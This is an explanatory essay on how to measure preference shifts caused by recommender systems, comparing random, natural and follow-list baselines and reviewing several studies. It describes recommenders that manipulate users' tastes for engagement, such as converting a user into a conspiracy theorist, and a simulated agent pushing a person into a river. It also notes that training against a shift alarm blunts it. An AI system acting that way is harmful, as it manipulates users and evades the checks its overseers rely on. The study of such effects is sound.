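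Random content changes people slowly and in no chosen direction, and it can't exploit anyone's particular weaknesses because it is selected without any information about them. In the cooking and football example, a recommender that showed only cooking would bring everyone to a ten-to-one preference for cooking after five items. The random feed takes about 100 items to bring just over half of them to a preference that strong, and some of them end up preferring cooking while others prefer football. The total shift grows in proportion to the number of items when they all push the same way, but only in proportion to the square root of that number when the direction is random.

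Both topics in the example were equally common and equally persuasive, yet the noise averaged out only on the logarithmic scale. The average preference for cooking fell from 0.80 to 0.53. Whether the random feed shifts preferences on average therefore depends partly on how the researcher measures them.

When topics are not equally likely to be drawn, random exposure pushes preferences toward the more common topic on any measurement scale. If cooking makes up 55% of the catalogue and football 45%, about 99.9% of people favour cooking by more than ten to one after 1,000 random items. Gaitonde and colleagues note that with unequal probabilities, everyone with some interest in all the topics ends up concentrated on the most common one. The result therefore depends on how the draw is weighted, and no weighting is neutral.

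The same happens if one topic is more engaging. If each cooking item still multiplies the ratio by 1.5 but each football item divides it by only 1.2, ten items of each raise the ratio from 4/3 to more than 12. The feed showed both topics equally often, but viewers' preferences shifted toward cooking because it had a stronger effect on them. Real catalogues surely contain some items that are more habit-forming than others, and a random feed shows people those items too.

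The random feed in Kalra's experiment also moved users' viewing in a particular direction, towards the average. The platform gave each user in the random group a made-up taste profile, chosen at random from a region around the average user's profile, and recommended posts to match, instead of drawing posts uniformly from its catalogue. Among the fifth of users who had previously seen the most toxic content, the number of toxic posts viewed fell by 49%, from 38 in the month. Among the fifth who had seen the least, it rose from 10 to 13. If tastes follow exposure at all, a feed like this should make users' tastes more alike.

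Dean and Morgenstern analyze where random recommendations lead preferences in general when people become less impressionable over time. Preferences approach the direction v that maximizes the average of (q · v)² over randomly drawn items q, which is roughly the direction that the items, weighted by their probabilities, have most in common. The pull disappears only if the draw is balanced, so that no single direction maximizes this average. The proof requires the person's preferences to start within 45° of v and puts some conditions on the step sizes.

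If a recommender draws items at random with the right probabilities, v will match a person's initial preferences, and the recommendations will keep that person's preferences roughly where they began. A company could use the same calculation to choose a different v and move people's preferences there, even though its feed draws every item at random and ignores how anyone reacts.

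## What a departure from either baseline can justify

People mostly measure preference shifts because they suspect that a recommender is doing harm. Suppose a campaigner learns that the invented viewer spends 50% of their time on politics, but would have spent 35% in a society without recommenders. To turn those 15 points into a complaint, the campaigner needs an argument along these lines:

1. The baseline is free of the recommender's influence.
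2. Change that is free of the recommender's influence is acceptable.
3. Any departure from the baseline is the recommender's doing.
4. So a large departure is a reason for concern.

The first premise is false for most current users because the effects of past recommendations persist when their feed changes, and a random feed also influences preferences. Even with a baseline free of both influences, the rest of the argument would need defending.

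### Is change without a recommender acceptable?

A person without a recommender is still influenced by friends, advertisers, newspapers and other apps, so a departure from the no-recommender baseline can be an improvement. For example, a man who would have taken up online gambling at 25 might become interested in climbing instead because of his video app. This would be a large departure from his baseline, and nearly everyone who knows him would be glad of it.

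There is reason to be less suspicious of natural preference change than of change under a recommender, though not to assume that natural change is good. Ordinary life influences people in many directions, and no company tunes all those influences to raise its own engagement figures.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 by asking what a system would do if engineers built it around natural preferences. In their "natural shifts" objective, the system chooses its policy to maximise

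E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | πₙₒₒₚ) · R(θ, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ].

Here R(θ, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that a person with preferences θ gives to the action aₜ, which takes the outside world from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁. The probability in front, called the natural reward evolution, is how likely the person would be to have preferences θ at step t if the system had always done nothing. So the system gets credit for an action only to the extent that the person would have approved of it with the preferences they would have had in that case.

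This works well for Bob, whom the system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows.

| | Bob with his natural outlook | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| System does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| System shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, a system that always shows Bob conspiracy theories scores 800, because he rates the first step −100 and each of the other nine 100. Doing nothing scores only 100. A system trained on what Bob thinks at each step will therefore convert him, and recommenders that maximise long-term engagement are trained in roughly this way. The total from converting him exceeds the total from doing nothing from the third step on. Under the natural shifts objective, converting him scores −1,000 and doing nothing still scores 100, so the system leaves him alone.

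Carroll and colleagues argue that taking the 800 to mean Bob is happier as a conspiracy theorist assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale. If natural Bob knew that his objection would be outweighed over a long enough period, he could change its score to −10,000. The other Bob could then raise his own score to match, and they could go on like this indefinitely.

### How natural preferences can reward influence

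The objective gives the wrong result for Derek, the would-be poet from the example adapted from Parfit. He is miserable as a poet and scores each step at −10. Let's say that his natural, ambitious self would score each step as a poet at 10, and that both selves would score a step without poetry at 0 (the 10 and the 0 are invented). After ten steps as a poet, the system's total is −100 by Derek's actual scores but 100 by his natural preferences.

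An objective based on natural preferences can still reward a system for changing someone. The system can't raise its score by changing the preferences used for scoring, because those are fixed by what would have happened if it had not acted. But it can raise its score by changing the actual person, if doing so brings about something the natural self wants. For example, if Derek's natural self wants to be a poet, the system can gain by making him one, even though he can't become a poet without coming to hate it.

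The same thing happens in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, where people who see only news keep trusting the site, and people who trust the site enjoy clickbait more than news. The natural shifts objective scores every recommendation by the preferences of these trusting readers. A system trained on it will therefore keep recommending clickbait indefinitely, even though the actual user stopped trusting the site after the first clickbait item.

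The objective also penalizes changes that improve a person's preferences. If a video app led someone to love the piano when she would otherwise never have cared about it, each hour of practice would be dull by the standard of her natural preferences and would count against the app.

### Forbidding any departure

One could instead require the system to leave preferences exactly as they would have been. Carroll and colleagues write this as a constraint. The system maximises the person's scores at the time,

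E[ Σₜ R(θₜ, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],  subject to  P(ξ | π) = P(ξ | πₙₒₒₚ),

where ξ is the whole course of the person's preferences. The constraint rules out every policy that counts as influence under their definition, however small the difference and however welcome the change.

This rule protects both Bob and Derek because it prevents the system from doing anything to either of them. Its weakness is that inaction is the only policy it allows in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. They also say that any choice of content on social media will influence the person who sees it, so a feed that obeyed the rule could hardly differ from whatever feed counted as "doing nothing".

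The rule is stranger with random content as the baseline. Random feeds can change people's tastes, so the rule would require a recommender to change them with the same probabilities, and a feed that left everyone's tastes unchanged would break it.

### Asking every version of the person

Carroll and colleagues propose a test that allows some influence. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU(π, θ) ≥ EU(πₙₒₒₚ, θ) for every θ,

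where EU(π, θ) is the total score that a person with preferences θ would expect to give the policy. Every version of the person that the system could bring about gets a veto, and each compares the policy with having no system. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another.

This adds the possibility of approving a change. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so an assistant may encourage either career. The earlier objectives don't check whether the different versions of a person agree. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which both versions of a person prefer the system to do nothing, one by 5 to 0 and the other by 25 to 20. A system that maximises the scores the person gives at the time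 will influence them anyway, because the influenced version gives higher scores to everything.

The test also avoids putting different selves on a common scale, since it compares each self only with itself. It resembles a rule from the philosophy of nudging. Carroll and colleagues describe L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's proposal that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Under this proposal, Bob's conversion would count as legitimate because he would approve of it afterwards. Richard Pettigrew suggested requiring approval both before and after a nudge, and unambiguous desirability extends this requirement to long sequences of nudges.

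The drawback is that a single objection is enough to fail the test. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100, but once energised she scores it at 100 and would want nudges even for her tired self. Bob's scores are the same, so the test rules out the trainer's nudges for the same reason that it rules out the conspiracy theories.

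The veto also extends to people who might never exist. Suppose Bob's system has a third option, science documentaries, which natural Bob scores at 20 and the conspiracy theorist at −150. Natural Bob prefers them to nothing, but the conspiracy theorist prefers nothing (−100) and vetoes them. He has a veto only because the system could create him, so a more powerful recommender has more possible selves to satisfy.

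The test is also sometimes too lenient. In an example that Carroll and colleagues admit is rather implausible, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and then he drinks two. The original Charlie approves, because he gets the two units he wanted. The frightened Charlie also thinks two units are better than one, so he doesn't object either. Every version of Charlie accepts the policy, though it has made him more miserable. He scored his days at −1 before the assistant intervened and scores them at −5 afterwards.

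The table shows what a system would do in each example.

| | Scores at the time | Natural shifts | Preferences must evolve as under inaction | Unambiguous desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Shows conspiracy theories | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Diana | Nudges her | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Derek | Does nothing | Pushes him into poetry | Does nothing | Does nothing |
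| News or clickbait | News until the last step | Clickbait | News | News |
| Charlie | Does nothing | Frightens him | Does nothing | Frightens him |

Every column except the first depends on a definition of doing nothing. Even the veto test therefore needs a baseline, and a feed has several possible baselines.

### Whose doing is a departure?

The campaigner's third premise blames the recommender for all 15 points between 35% and 50%. If the 35% is right, the recommender did make a difference of 15 points. But other things may have been necessary too. Suppose there was an election during the two years, and the viewer's interest in politics would have turned out like this:

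| | No election | Election |
|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 20% | 35% |
| Recommender | 25% | 50% |

The recommender adds 5 points in a quiet period and 15 in an election. Ten of those 15 points required both the recommender and the election, and there is no fact about which of the two produced them. It is fine to say that the recommender caused the 15 points, but not that the election, the politicians and the viewer played no part.

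A departure from the random-content baseline may even mean that the recommender did not change someone's tastes, while random content would have.

A system can also cause a change without aiming at it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent learns to push the person into the river and take the short route. An agent trained with their method takes the long route, because its training gives it no credit for moving the person. But when the researchers made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short route.

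A recommender could behave like the second agent, shifting someone's tastes by accident and then serving the new tastes very efficiently. Accidental shifts also needn't cancel out. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a case where the content a person finds most interesting, given their current view of the world, would also radicalise them. A recommender designed only to show interesting content would then push such people in one direction.

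Measuring the departure can't tell these cases apart. That requires looking at what the recommender's training rewards, and whether it would still have made the same recommendations if they had no effect on anybody's tastes. The distinction affects the remedy, because a company can remove the reward if the training rewards the change, but removing it may do little if the change is a side effect.

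### A large departure as an alarm

The cases of Bob and Diana are the clearest problem for treating a large departure as grounds for concern. They have the same actions, the same scores and the same departure from inaction, but most people would object to Bob's conspiracy theories, and many would welcome Diana's nudge. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may not be possible to work out the right answer from the mathematical structure alone. They accept that the model must have left out whatever makes the cases different, but doubt that anyone could put everything relevant into a model of a real platform. They also don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since a trainer that ignores her wishes may be paternalistic.

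The measure D from the 2022 paper subtracts the score that the baseline self would give from the score that the actual self gives. Over ten steps of conspiracy theories, Bob's D is 0 for the first step and 200 for each of the other nine, or 1,800 in total. Diana's D, with ten nudges, is also 1,800. Derek's D, after ten steps as a poet, is −200, because he dislikes what his baseline self would have liked. A company that investigated only high values of D would look into Bob and Diana but not Derek. Investigating large negative values as well would include Derek, but it wouldn't distinguish Bob from Diana.

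Carroll and colleagues treated a departure from the baseline in 2022 as a reason to investigate, and didn't present the baseline as an ideal, so its limits don't show that it is useless. They wrote that "we don't know what good shifts are", and they used more than one baseline to avoid relying on only one.

They also point out that ordinary engagement measures don't penalize a recommender for changing people's preferences. A recommender could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still score well if the person stayed engaged. A crude warning that preferences have shifted is an improvement on such measures.

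An alarm needs much weaker premises than a complaint does. Natural change needn't be good, and a departure needn't be harmful. Harmful recommenders just have to set off the alarm more often than harmless ones. Say that a company considers 100 recommenders, of which 10 would do harm, and that the alarm goes off for 8 of those 10 and for 30 of the 90 harmless ones. Then 8 of the 38 flagged recommenders are harmful, or 21%, against 2 of the 62 others, or 3%. It would be unfair to ban the 38, but sensible to look at them first. (If the alarm went off equally often for both kinds, it would be no better than picking recommenders out of a hat, and nobody yet has the data from real platforms to say which is the case.)

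A large departure from either baseline can justify an investigation, a delay before launch or a request for more data, but not, by itself, a verdict of manipulation. Investigators would still have to find out whether people welcome the change, whether they welcomed it before it happened, and whether the company profits from it.

An alarm is also less informative once engineers train a recommender not to set it off, as the penalty in the 2022 paper does.

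### Comparing two feeds directly

Much of the trouble with these baselines comes from treating one alternative as the natural one. A company with two rankings can give each to a random half of its users and compare the results, so it doesn't need a baseline.

The 2025 experiment that used a browser extension to rerank people's X feeds took this approach. Some participants saw fewer posts expressing hostility to political opponents and others saw more, and the researchers compared each group with people whose feeds kept X's own order. After ten days, feelings towards the other party were about two points warmer on a 100-point scale among people who saw fewer of these posts, and about two points colder among those who saw more. The experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off can also be treated as a comparison of two feeds, without assuming that the chronological one is neutral.

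Such experiments can show which of these feeds the platform should run. They can also support a complaint. If a platform could leave its users less hostile without giving up much, and chooses not to, critics can object without any theory of what people would be like in a world without feeds. Similarly, American courts often ask people who sue over a dangerous product to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

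The critics do have to say openly which outcome is better. That is fairly easy for hostility but much harder for the invented viewer's interest in politics, which one person sees as an obsession and another as good citizenship. Two feeds may also both be bad, in which case a direct comparison only shows which is less bad.

### Reporting several baselines

Researchers who want a baseline can use several, report them all, and check whether the conclusion depends on the choice. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation it largely doesn't. The four trained recommenders rank in the same order on D whether it is measured from initial preferences or from random content, so someone who distrusts one of these baselines can still accept the ranking.

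Agreement between baselines is weaker evidence if they share a fault. A study of today's users could compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological feed, a random feed and the users' initial preferences, and find the same small effect each time because years of earlier recommendations had already influenced the users. Researchers should therefore use baselines that could be wrong in different ways. They should also choose them before seeing the results, since otherwise they could probably find three that agree.

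### A reference feed made from what people follow

Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, would let each user's choices determine the baseline. They divide the content a platform could show a user into what the user has agreed to see, such as posts from friends and accounts they follow, and what the platform adds, such as adverts and suggested posts. By default, the reference feed is a uniform random draw from the content the user has agreed to see. This is a random-policy baseline, but each user has their own catalogue and has had some say in what it contains.

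The platform may still filter and add content, as long as its feed remains similar enough to the reference feed. An auditor checks this in four steps:

1. The platform produces both feeds for a given user, who can be made up, with m posts in each.
2. The auditor shuffles the two feeds so as not to know which is which.
3. The auditor fits the same statistical model to each feed and compares the estimated parameters.
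4. The platform fails if the squared difference, scaled by how precisely a post reveals the parameters, exceeds (2/m) · χ²ᵣ(1 − α).

In the threshold, r is the number of parameters, α is the rate of false alarms the auditor will tolerate, and χ²ᵣ(1 − α) is a value from a standard statistical table. Suppose the only parameter is the share of political posts and α is 5%, so the table value is 3.84. With 50 posts in each feed, the threshold is about 0.154. If 20% of the reference feed and 30% of the platform's feed are political, the scaled difference is 0.1² / (0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.06, and the platform passes. If 40% of the platform's feed is political, the scaled difference is 0.25, and the platform fails. But with 200 posts in each feed, the threshold drops to 0.038, and the platform fails at 30% too. Whether the same 10-point departure is acceptable depends on how many posts the auditor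 looks at, so somebody still has to decide how large a difference matters.

*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) argues that earlier audits of this kind are calibrated to protect a hypothetical "most gullible" user. Real people may be much harder to sway, in which case the auditor will report too many violations.

The audit that Cen and colleagues propose checks whether a platform is showing a user something very different from what they signed up for. They argue that feeds that pass would lead a user to similar decisions, but the auditor examines only posts, not users' preferences. They accept that someone who follows conspiracy theorists will have a reference feed full of conspiracy theories, and they recommend other rules alongside theirs.

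Following an account may not amount to consent, though. In the X experiment, switching on the algorithm made people more likely to follow conservative activists. A reference feed built from their follow lists, as in Cen and colleagues' baseline, would count those accounts as the users' own choice, whatever led them to follow them. That may be right for a rule about consent, but it makes the feed a poor guide to what people would have liked without a recommender.

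### Accounts that follow fixed rules

Researchers can also find out what a recommender does when no person is choosing the videos. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had four automated accounts replay the first 60 videos from each of 125 real people's viewing histories, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. For the next 60 videos, one account kept copying the real person, the second always took the top sidebar suggestion, the third picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

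On average, the accounts that followed the recommender watched less partisan videos than the ones that copied real people. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. The researchers deliberately oversampled histories dominated by far-right content, which made up 1.12% of their sample of American desktop users but 93 of the 125 histories they used. They conclude that since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch has mostly reflected their own preferences, and that recommendations have if anything had a moderating role.

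The experiment is good evidence against the idea that YouTube leads passive viewers to extreme videos, but weaker evidence about what the recommender adds to the viewing of people who choose what they watch. Hosseinmardi and colleagues subtract the viewing of the rule-following account from the copied history and call the difference the user's "preference". But the real users also saw recommendations and probably clicked on some of them, so the copied history reflects both the person and the recommender, while the rule-following account's viewing reflects only the recommender. Measuring what the recommender adds would require knowing what the same person would watch without it.

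A user's videos might have an average partisanship of 0.10, while a bot that follows the sidebar gets 0.05. Without any recommendations, the same user might have averaged 0.15 by going straight to their favourite far-right channels, in which case the recommender moderates their viewing. Or they might have averaged 0.02 because they would never have found those channels, in which case the recommender makes their viewing more partisan. The bot would average 0.05 in both cases.

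A second experiment tested how quickly recommendations change when an account starts watching different videos. After watching mostly far-right news, an account switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions practically disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the account had watched 30 or 120 videos before the switch. They lasted longer on the homepage, and longer there after 120 videos than after 30.

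This result is reassuring, at least about the sidebar, for a person who has already lost interest in far-right videos. It doesn't show how a person loses interest, or whether the recommender helps. The automated account switched because it was programmed to, and it had no tastes that the earlier videos could have changed.
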